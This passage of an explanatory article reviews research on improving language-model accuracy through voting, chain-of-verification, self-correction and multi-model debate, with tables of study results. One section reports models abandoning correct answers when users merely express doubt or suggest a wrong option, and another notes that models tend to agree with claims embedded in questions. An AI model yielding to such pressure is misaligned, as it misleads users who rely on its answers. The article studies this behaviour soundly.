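Reasoning models were not always more consistent, since o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o on all three sets. Lin and colleagues also gave the models ten relationships in a family tree of 11 people and asked for the rest. DeepSeek-R1's answers made one person both a great-grandfather and a grandmother. The scores on this task count answers that conflict with the true family tree, so they are simply error rates. They ranged from 2% for o4-mini to 84% for DeepSeek-V2-16B.

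Voting on each pair of dates would remove mistakes that vary from sample to sample, but not those that most samples share. It could also introduce new conflicts. If three samples put three events in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities place A before B, B before C and C before A.

Lin and colleagues instead repaired the answers by reversing those that conflicted with the program's order. This recovered the true order when the model had made few mistakes, but removed the contradictions without correcting the mistakes when it had made many. After the same repair on questions about the locations of US states, GPT-4o's answers produced a map close to the real one, while the map from Qwen2-7B's answers had no contradictions but placed the states almost at random.

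## Can a model find and fix errors by checking its own answer?

Self-checking can correct a mistake that appears in every sample, which voting cannot do, but only if the model detects the mistake. Self-checking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### How chain-of-verification works

Dhuliawala and colleagues divide the work into four steps. The request for politicians born in New York, mentioned in the first section, goes through them as follows:

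1. The model drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. The model reads the request and the draft, and writes questions that check the draft's claims, such as where each person was born.
3. The model answers the questions, giving Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. The model rewrites the list using these answers. Trump stays, and Clinton and Bloomberg drop out.

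The model answers without a search engine, so the method can work only if the model can give more accurate answers than those in its draft, which it often can. When Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right, but about 70% of its answers were right when it was asked a separate question about each name.

The paper compares four forms of the method. In the *joint* form, the model writes the questions and answers in one pass, with the draft still in the prompt. In the *two-step* form, it answers from a new prompt that contains all the questions but not the draft. In the *factored* form, it answers each question in a separate prompt, also without the draft, so the answers cannot influence one another. *Factor-and-revise* adds a step in which the model checks, in another prompt for each question, whether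 the new answer is consistent with the draft's claim. The model then uses the results to write the final version.

If the prompt includes a draft that wrongly lists Bloomberg as born in New York, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where he was born, and the check then seems to confirm the mistake. A new prompt without the draft removes that influence, but the same model still answers the question. If it has learned the wrong birthplace, it will probably repeat it, as with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

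### What it gains on facts, and what it loses

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested Llama 65B on four tasks. Two asked for lists, scored by precision, the share of listed items that are correct. The third asked factual questions with multi-part answers, such as who invented the printing press and when. Its score, F1, also accounts for correct answers the model left out. The fourth asked for biographies, scored by the share of statements that a separate fact-checking program found to be supported.

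| Form | Lists from Wikidata: precision | Lists from Wikipedia categories: precision | Factual questions: F1 | Biographies: supported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9% |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7% |
| Factor-and-revise | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

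The model did better on every task when it answered without the draft than when it used the joint form. The two-step and factored forms each did best on one kind of list, but with only about 55 questions of each kind, the difference between them may be due to chance.

On the lists, the method worked mainly by deleting names. With the two-step form, the average number of wrong names per Wikidata list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of more than a third, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. The biographies lost a smaller share of their right statements. Factor-and-revise reduced the average number of statements per biography from 16.6 to 12.3. Given the scores in the table, wrong statements fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, and right ones only from about 9.3 to 8.8. On the factual questions, the revised answers contained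 more of the right items than the drafts did, so revision can also add facts.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) makes verification part of a model's training to try to keep more of the right answers. The training examples contain written checks of factual claims, and the training is designed to keep the model from learning to produce the false claims in them. Other methods in the paper's comparison reduced wrong answers mainly by having the model decline to answer, which also eliminated many right answers, while the models trained to verify lost few.

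On biographies, the largest gain from one form to the next, almost eight points, came from the explicit search for contradictions. This step compares two statements that the model made in separate prompts, so it is a small test of consistency across questions. It can go wrong when the question does not match the claim. In the paper's example, a draft says that the Mexican-American War followed the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The checking question is when Texas seceded from Mexico. The answer is 1836, which the paper treats as an inconsistency. Both dates are right, because Texas was independent for the nine years in between. Such a mismatch could make the model delete a true statement.

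The wording of the checking questions matters too. On the Wikipedia lists, factored checks reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. Unlike an open question, a yes/no question suggests an answer, and Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed in a few examples from ChatGPT that the model tended to agree with the claim in the question whether or not it was true.

All these tests concern stated facts. The paper does not address other kinds of error, such as incorrect reasoning steps, and lists this as a limitation. Reasoning steps are harder to check one at a time, because a step can be true by itself and still be the wrong step to take. In sample 5 of the baker's problem, the model added 9 rolls to 24 when it should have subtracted them. If it is asked in a separate prompt what 24 + 9 is, it will answer 33, and the check will pass. Finding the mistake requires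 reading the step together with the problem.

### Does chain-of-verification help with reasoning?

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested the method on reasoning, mathematics and code, using about 100 questions from each dataset. The table gives some of the results, averaged over several models. AQUA contains algebra word problems, and HumanEval contains programming tasks.

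| Test | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Chain-of-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| MATH | 75.1% | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| AQUA | 61.2% | 60.2% | 71.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| GPQA | 18.6% | 16.5% | 37.4% |
| HumanEval | 72.7% | 60.1% | 77.0% |

The biggest gain, on GPQA, is the least convincing, because the plain prompt's 18.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.5% here, although it averaged 34.2% with single samples in Bahuguna's study of voting. Scores that low suggest a problem with the prompt or with how the program read the answers, and chain-of-verification may have raised accuracy partly by avoiding that problem. On GSM8K, an ordinary chain of thought did about as well as chain-of-verification. The gains on MATH and AQUA are better evidence that the method can help with reasoning.

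Those gains required more tokens. On MATH problems, chain-of-verification used an average of 2,019 tokens per question, compared with 791 for the plain prompt. The extra tokens would have been enough for at least one more sample, but Tie and colleagues did not compare the method with a vote that used the same number of tokens. They also report that they called the model only once per question. If so, the draft was still in the prompt during the checks, as in the joint form, which was the weakest on facts. They conclude that, for models with built-in reasoning, self-correction methods as a group add only marginal gains and take more time.

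A later test on code found less benefit. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied chain-of-verification to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on programming problems that banned certain techniques. The share of programs that worked and obeyed the restrictions stayed about the same, though most of the models used slightly more techniques absent from human solutions. The study measured creativity, not factual accuracy.

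### Rereading the draft

In plain self-correction, the model rereads the whole draft without first turning it into separate questions. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a draft, then writes feedback on it and revises it up to four times. The prompts ask for specific feedback. For example, given a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time, the model writes that the loop is slow and suggests the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

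Having models check and revise their own answers raised scores by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. Many of these tasks had no single right answer, such as making a conversational reply more engaging. On grade-school mathematics, the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

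This kind of help explained some of the success reported in other early studies, where a program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the revision once the answer was right. The model could therefore correct wrong answers without any risk of changing right ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran up to two rounds of revision with and without the answer key in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

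| Condition | GPT-3.5: GSM8K | GPT-3.5: CommonsenseQA | GPT-4: GSM8K | GPT-4: CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9% | 75.8% | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| Revision stops when the key says the answer is right | 84.3% | 89.7% | 97.5% | 85.5% |
| Two rounds without the key | 74.7% | 41.8% | 89.0% | 80.0% |

The gain from using the answer key does not require any skill at checking. CommonsenseQA questions have five options. A program that made up to two random guesses at each question GPT-3.5 got wrong, without repeating an option, would correct half of those answers. It would score 87.9%, almost as high as GPT-3.5's own score with the key.

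Without the answer key, the models had to decide for themselves whether to change an answer, and accuracy fell. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it replaced a correct one with a wrong one more often than the reverse. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly answered $75, but when the next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, it wrote that it had made a mistake calculating the spending. CommonsenseQA questions usually have several wrong options that look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushed it toward a different option.

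Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the Self-Refine tests, in which the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The initial prompt did not make clear that every concept was required, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. Self-Refine had raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the initial prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts without revision, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. At least part of the original gain therefore came from clearer instructions.

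### Repaired answers minus spoiled answers

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on how many wrong answers it repairs and how many right ones it spoils. If *A* is the initial accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers repaired and *s* the share of right answers spoiled, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*)*r* − *As*

Tie and colleagues found that, with chain-of-verification, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers on three difficult tests and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. At those rates, a model that initially got 80 of 100 questions right would correct about 8 of its 20 wrong answers and spoil 6 of its 80 right ones, raising its accuracy only from 80% to 82%. The gain is small because the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones, which nearly offsets its being over five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

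Under this formula, revision raises accuracy only if *A* is below the break-even point *r*/(*r* + *s*), which is about 84% in this example. If the rates stay constant, each round moves accuracy closer to that point, from above or below. A model that started at 95% would therefore fall to about 90% after one round and keep falling toward 84% with more rounds.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted repaired and spoiled answers for 29 open models. The study used GSM8K, yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. Four cases show how the balance varies:

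| Model and test | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 130 of 270 (48.1%) | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27 of 99 (27.3%) | 31 of 1,220 (2.5%) | −0.3 |

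The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because it started with many right answers and few wrong ones.

The 25.5-point gain for the smaller Llama is probably misleading. Its first answers were right only 17.4% of the time, but in Oh and Lee's tests a single sample from Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.2% of the time on GSM8K. The first prompt or its settings must have lowered the model's accuracy, and the second attempt recovered part of the loss. This resembles the flaw that Huang and colleagues found in the Self-Refine test.

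The wording of the instruction to revise also affects the balance between repaired and spoiled answers. Zhang held the first answers fixed and tried five instructions on 11 models, using the BoolQ questions. The instructions ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to change it. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and instructions that pushed for a change increased the number of spoiled answers more than the number of repaired ones.

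A program could avoid some of the damage from revision by predicting, from the first answer alone, whether revising it will help. Zhang trained such programs on signals like the model's confidence. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the program selected raised it to 86.0%. The approach can also miss large gains. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the program to select answers left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records do not confirm that every program was tested on questions separate from those used to build it.

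Stronger models may also repair a smaller share of their mistakes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 difficult versions of GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, repaired 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired 16.7%. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. However, the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors and repaired about five of them, so the difference could be due to chance. Li also found that all three models did worse when they were told where the error was.

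### Answers that are easy to check

If the main problem is that models cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, revision should work better when answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. Their easiest task to check was SAT, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. For "(A or B) and (not A or C)", one solution makes A and C true and B false. Finding a solution can take many attempts when the formula is long, but checking one only requires filling in the values.

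They also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The model reread and revised its SAT answers in one step, but on the other two it wrote a critique before revising. The table gives repaired and spoiled answers as percentages of all questions. The BBEH columns cover only questions without answer options.

| Model | SAT: repaired | SAT: spoiled | BBEH: repaired | BBEH: spoiled | Last Exam: repaired | Last Exam: spoiled |
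|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 12.7 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 14.8 | 9.6 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro; 2.5 Pro on Last Exam) | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

On SAT, the models almost never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, raising accuracy from 35% to 65% for Mistral Large, from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro.

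The five gains on Humanity's Last Exam were smaller and arose differently, and only those of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5% only because it had so many wrong answers to change. In revising, it kept 23% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. A model that could recognize its own right answers would show a much larger difference between these two rates.

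Stav and colleagues compared the many different tasks within BBEH to see which kinds gained most from revision. Two other models rated how easily someone could verify the answers to each task and how much reasoning it required. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning required. On tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films, results improved little or got worse.

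The researchers also found that revision usually helped a little in word games, where there is often no single right move and revising is more like getting a second opinion. It failed most clearly with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. The model changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

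Revision took two or three calls to the model, but Stav and colleagues compared it only with a single answer, not with a vote over the same number of calls. On SAT, a program could also check the assignment directly with almost no computation. Their results therefore show where self-correction can raise accuracy, but not whether it is the best use of the extra computation. Researchers who study debate use self-correction as a control for this reason, as the next section describes.

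### Do models judge answers by the standard they used to write them?

Self-checking assumes that a model judges correctness by the same standard when it reviews an answer as when it writes one. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* tested this assumption on ten models and 491 concepts. In each test, a model had to produce something with a required property and then, in a related prompt, judge whether the output had that property. For example, it had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the new question.

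Some judgments agree by luck, so the paper adjusts for chance:

adjusted agreement = (*C* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of cases where the output and the judgment agree, and *p* is the share expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13.

In one test, similar to checking a chain of thought, the model wrote a right answer with deliberately bad reasoning and then judged the reasoning. The average score was 0.58, but GPT-5 scored −0.05, about the same as chance. A low score could mean that the model overlooked a flaw it had just written, or that it had not written a real flaw. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain a low score, because when the researchers repeated 200 tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs gave the most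 common result for that test.

A model with a stable misconception will approve its own wrong answers, so higher agreement is not always better for self-correction. A tendency to answer yes would also raise agreement on some tests, as the paper acknowledges. The link between consistency and medical mistakes, mentioned in the first section, appeared only in comparisons between models. Within a single model, the concepts applied most consistently were not detectably more prone to mistakes. The finding therefore depends on differences among ten models and does not establish that consistency causes the mistakes.

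### When a user questions a right answer

In a conversation, a model often reviews its answer because a user has expressed doubt. For *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. After each right answer, they sent eight follow-up messages in random order. In one they asked "Are you sure?", in another they claimed that most people disagreed, and in another they suggested a particular wrong option. None of the messages contained new evidence, so a model had no good reason to change its answer.

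| Model | First answers right | Right answers that changed at least once | Accuracy after follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.7% | 30 of 621 (5%) | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 33 of 578 (6%) | 98.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 103 of 640 (16%) | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 260 of 643 (40%) | 89.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 347 of 664 (52%) | 86.3% |

The last column is an average over all the follow-up rounds. It can exceed the initial accuracy because it covers only questions the model first answered correctly. A higher average is therefore not evidence for Li and colleagues' suggestion that some models used the extra rounds to recover from errors.

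Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy of the nine models and changed its right answers most often. Many of the changes were temporary. In 173 cases it stayed wrong for at least two rounds and then returned to the right answer, and in 94 it switched between right and wrong at least three times. To take the timing into account, Li and colleagues also used a score that gives earlier rounds more weight:

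score = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*γ*ⁱ

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if the answer in round *i* is right and 0 if not, and *γ* is a number below one half. On this score, eight of the nine reasoning models did significantly better than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Claude 4.5 was the exception.

Suggesting a specific wrong option was the most or second most effective way to get every model to change its answer. Claiming to be an expert was the least effective overall. Claude 4.5 was especially sensitive to the claim that most people disagreed. The models' confidence only weakly predicted whether they would change a right answer. They changed 9.3% of the right answers in the lowest third by confidence, compared with 6.2% in the highest third.

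The researchers challenged only correct answers, so the test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer, not how often it fixes a wrong one. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, even though it would never correct a mistake.

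## Does debate between models beat a simple vote at the same cost?

In a debate, a model reads other responses, which may contain a step it missed, whereas a model that reviews its own answer has only its own reasoning to work from. Reading those responses takes extra compute, so a fair test compares debate with a vote that uses the same total amount, but early studies rarely made that comparison.

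### How a debate runs

In the protocol of Du and colleagues, outlined in the first section, each instance reads the others' full responses before updating its answer. This exchange can repeat for any number of rounds, using the latest responses each time. If the instances still disagree at the end, a vote usually decides the final answer.

In one example from Du and colleagues, each face of a cube carries a positive whole number, and each corner carries the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there. The corner numbers add up to 1,001, and the question asks for the sum of the face numbers. Three instances answered 18, 1,001 and 31, so a vote would have tied. After one exchange, all three gave the correct answer, 31. The solution is hard to find but easy to check. If the pairs of opposite faces are *a* and *b*, *c* and *d*, and *e* and *f*, the corner numbers add up to (*a*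 + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*e* + *f*). Since 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, the face numbers add up to 7 + 11 + 13, or 31. Du and colleagues also found cases where every instance began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one.

They tested the protocol on ChatGPT, mostly with three instances and two rounds:

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One response, then self-correction | 72.1% | 75.0% |
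| Vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

The debate used at least six responses per question, while a vote among three instances uses three. Debate's four-point lead on GSM8K is also no larger than each method's margin of error, which was about four points. Debate also did better than a single response on biographies and exam questions, but Du and colleagues did not report voting results for those tasks. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang and colleagues later gave debate and voting the same number of responses on GSM8K and found no advantage for debate.

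### Sparse, centralized, role-based and mixed-model debate

The amount of reading grows quickly with the size of the group. If each of *n* debaters reads all the others' responses, a round involves *n*(*n* − 1) readings, or 90 for a group of ten. In a *sparse* debate, each debater reads only a few of the others' responses, so a group of ten needs 20 readings if each debater reads two. In a *centralized* debate, one instance reads all the responses and writes the updated answer for the group.

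Other variants change who takes part. In *role-based* debate, the prompts assign the debaters different roles, such as mathematician and lawyer, or opposing answers to defend before a model that acts as judge. In *mixed-model* debate, the debaters are different models, which may make different mistakes.

### Five debaters or five votes

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of having several answers from the effect of exchanging them. Five instances of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to common sense and medicine. The researchers took a vote over these first answers, then let the instances debate for two, three or five rounds and voted again. They tried each number of rounds with full, sparse and centralized exchanges, making nine kinds of debate. The table gives average accuracy.

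| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debates | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote over the five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote did better even though a two-round debate among five instances takes 15 responses, three times as many.

For Qwen, however, the vote's whole lead came from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the debate setup that did best overall scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote still led by about two points when arithmetic was excluded.

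The arithmetic result is odd because a single response from Qwen was right 81% of the time, more often than the debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found that debate was no less accurate than a single response on average across 23 models. They warn that debaters often quote one another's answers before giving their own, so a program that takes the first answer it finds may record the wrong one. It is unclear whether this happened in the earlier study.

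Choi and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and found debate and voting within half a point of each other on GSM8K and on a common-sense test. They also tried giving the debaters different characters. In that setup, voting scored higher on GSM8K (93.7% to 89.0%), but debate scored higher on medical questions (84.2% to 82.4%).

### Why an exchange may leave accuracy unchanged

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model a debater as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The debater gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. When it reads another debater's answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight.

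Suppose a debater has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it is right with probability 3/5, or 60%. It then reads one response from a debater that is also right 60% of the time. If that response is right, the weights become 4 and 2, and the probability rises to 4/6. If it is wrong, they become 3 and 3, and the probability falls to 3/6. The expected probability after the exchange is

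0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

which is where it started. A process whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that debate is a martingale in this model whenever the responses a debater reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. Some debates move toward the right answer and others away from it, but the two effects cancel out.

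If the model is right, debate can make the final vote less accurate. In the earlier example with two possible answers, a vote among five independent samples raised accuracy from 60% to 68%. If five debaters instead end up agreeing on every question, and each is still right 60% of the time, the final vote is also right only 60% of the time.

The result depends on debaters counting answers rather than weighing the arguments for them. Suppose a right answer usually comes with a more convincing argument and adds 2 to its weight, while a wrong answer adds 1. The expected probability in the example then rises to 0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6, or about 63%. If wrong answers have the more convincing arguments, it falls to about 57%.

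Choi and colleagues report that their debaters' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the martingale model predicts. Ferreira and colleagues found a net improvement, with debaters changing a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. This conflicts with a strict martingale, but it doesn't show that the debaters weighed arguments. If all five debaters in the example adopted the majority's answer, their average accuracy would rise from 60% to 68%, but a vote would reach the same 68% without any debate.

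Choi and colleagues tested two modified debates, and the results fit this explanation. In one, debaters kept any answer that matched the majority. In the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both changes raised Qwen's average accuracy in a two-round debate from 73.3% to about 76%, still just below the vote. When the researchers instead used the answer key to make debaters keep any right answer, average accuracy reached about 83% in longer debates. Debaters can beat a vote only if they can sometimes recognize the right answer when it is in the minority.

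### Nine responses each

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate and voting with the same number of responses, using 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three instances debated for three rounds, producing nine responses, while the vote used nine independent samples. On most tests, each model answered 100 questions.

| Test | One response | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
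| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.5% | 60.8% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

Debate and voting both raised accuracy on every test. Voting beat debate by a statistically significant margin on CommonsenseQA, but the differences between the two methods on GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA were not significant.

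Debate and voting generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many when input tokens are also counted. Debate took only 1.6 times as long because hardware can process input tokens together but must generate new ones one at a time.

Most of the benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate test with ten teams of different models, accuracy was 84.6% for a vote over the first answers and 87.2% after one exchange. It stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% over the next three exchanges.

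Giving debaters characters to play made them less accurate. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual characters, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles and a Soviet-era bureaucrat, and chose the most dissimilar trio for each model. Average accuracy in debate fell from 91.2% to 88.5% on GSM8K and from 78.3% to 73.9% on CommonsenseQA. Trios of nearly identical characters did even worse, which suggests that playing any role made these small models less accurate and that variety made up a little of the loss.

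The study also shows that token limits can change the result of a comparison. A debate's transcript grows every round, and with some reasoning models it filled all the space available for text, so the final answers came back empty and were counted as wrong. This made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting in one set of comparisons, but the difference almost disappeared with more space. On GPQA, a limit of 4,096 tokens favored debate instead. It cut off some models' reasoning before they reached an answer, which hurt independent samples more than debaters, who could build on one another's answers. When the researchers raised the limit, debate went from 3.2 points ahead of voting to 0.6 points behind.

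Some of the remaining differences may have similar causes. With three Qwen3.5 models, debate beat the vote on GSM8K by four to seven points, but for all three the vote also scored below a single response. That is unusual for voting on arithmetic problems and suggests a problem with the samples.

### Do the other responses help?

Debate could raise accuracy by letting models revise their answers or by showing them other models' responses. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these effects with a *reflection control*, in which models revised for as many rounds as in debate but saw no other model's response. In a second control, models read reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without adding arguments about the question. Each group had ten instances of one model, which answered over three rounds before a final vote.

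The researchers used GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Model and test | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Reflection control | Tokens per problem: debate | Tokens per problem: reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
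| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored below the reflection control in all six rows and used two to three times as many tokens, mostly for reading. It was significantly worse than the better control for Qwen and Ministral, but not for Llama. Qwen did better on GSM-Hard after reading texts about unrelated problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that these texts may have contained useful arithmetic steps.

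Sparse debate, in which each Qwen debater read responses from two others instead of nine, cut token use on GSM-Hard from 18,240 to 8,251. Its accuracy was 59.7%, still below the control's 61.0%.

The gains over a single response are harder to interpret. A single response from Qwen was right on only 25.6% of GSM-Hard problems, perhaps because the first prompt limited the explanation to four lines. Some of the benefit of revising may therefore come from the extra room to work. The study shows what reading other responses adds to revision, but it doesn't compare debate with a vote over 30 independent samples, which would use the same amount of compute.

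Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the losses partly to conformity. On MMLU-Hard, agreement among the Qwen instances reached 90.1% in debate and 81.7% in the reflection control. They also report that debaters adopted the most common answer from the previous round between 26.5% and 85.5% of the time, depending on the model and test. This rate probably overstates how often debaters switched to the majority answer. When models read about unrelated multiple-choice questions, their answers still counted as conforming about 25% of the time, as expected by chance with four options. The measure therefore seems to count every matching answer, including those from debaters who had agreed with the majority from the start.

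On 5.7% to 32.3% of problems, at least one debater gave the right answer but the final vote missed it. The paper's figures imply that this happened more often in the reflection control in five of the six rows. Instances that don't influence one another keep a wider range of answers, and on a question with four options, one of ten varied answers will often be right by luck. The loss of right answers therefore comes from voting, and debate usually reduces it by making the answers more alike.

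The clearest evidence of harm from debate comes from Ministral on GSM-Hard. In 100 of 300 attempts, the reflection control reached the right answer and debate did not. In 56 of those 100, most of the debaters had been right before they read one another's responses, so a vote over their first answers would have been correct.

Debate also did worse than the reflection control with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scoring 58.6% against 63.0% in a smaller test on GSM-Hard. Agreement reached 96.5%, and no group changed its answer in the last round.

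Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on 100 questions from each benchmark. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72.0%, compared with 73.6% for the reflection control and 73.0% for a vote over the first answers. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90.0%, compared with 87.0% for the reflection control and 86.0% for the vote, but a lead of three or four questions is weak evidence. Debate also used about 21,500 tokens, while a single response used about 1,500 and was right 85.0% of the time. The debaters changed their answers in only 2% to 6% of cases per round.

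### Teams of different models

A team of different models should gain more from debate than a team made up of copies of one model. Ferreira and colleagues found some support for this. When most of a team's first answers were wrong, debate led mixed teams to the right answer 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model.

Voting was still more accurate than debate for mixed teams. Across 80 teams of three models, debate averaged 88.4%, while a vote over three samples from each member averaged 89.4%. This result is compatible with the rate of overturned majorities, because that rate compares the final answers of a debate with only three first answers. A vote over nine samples can correct many of the same mistakes, and debate also overturns some correct majorities.

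The benefit of mixing models came mainly from having several models' answers, rather than from debate. Some teams of weak or middling models beat their best member by at least ten points. On average, these teams beat that member by 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 points with voting.

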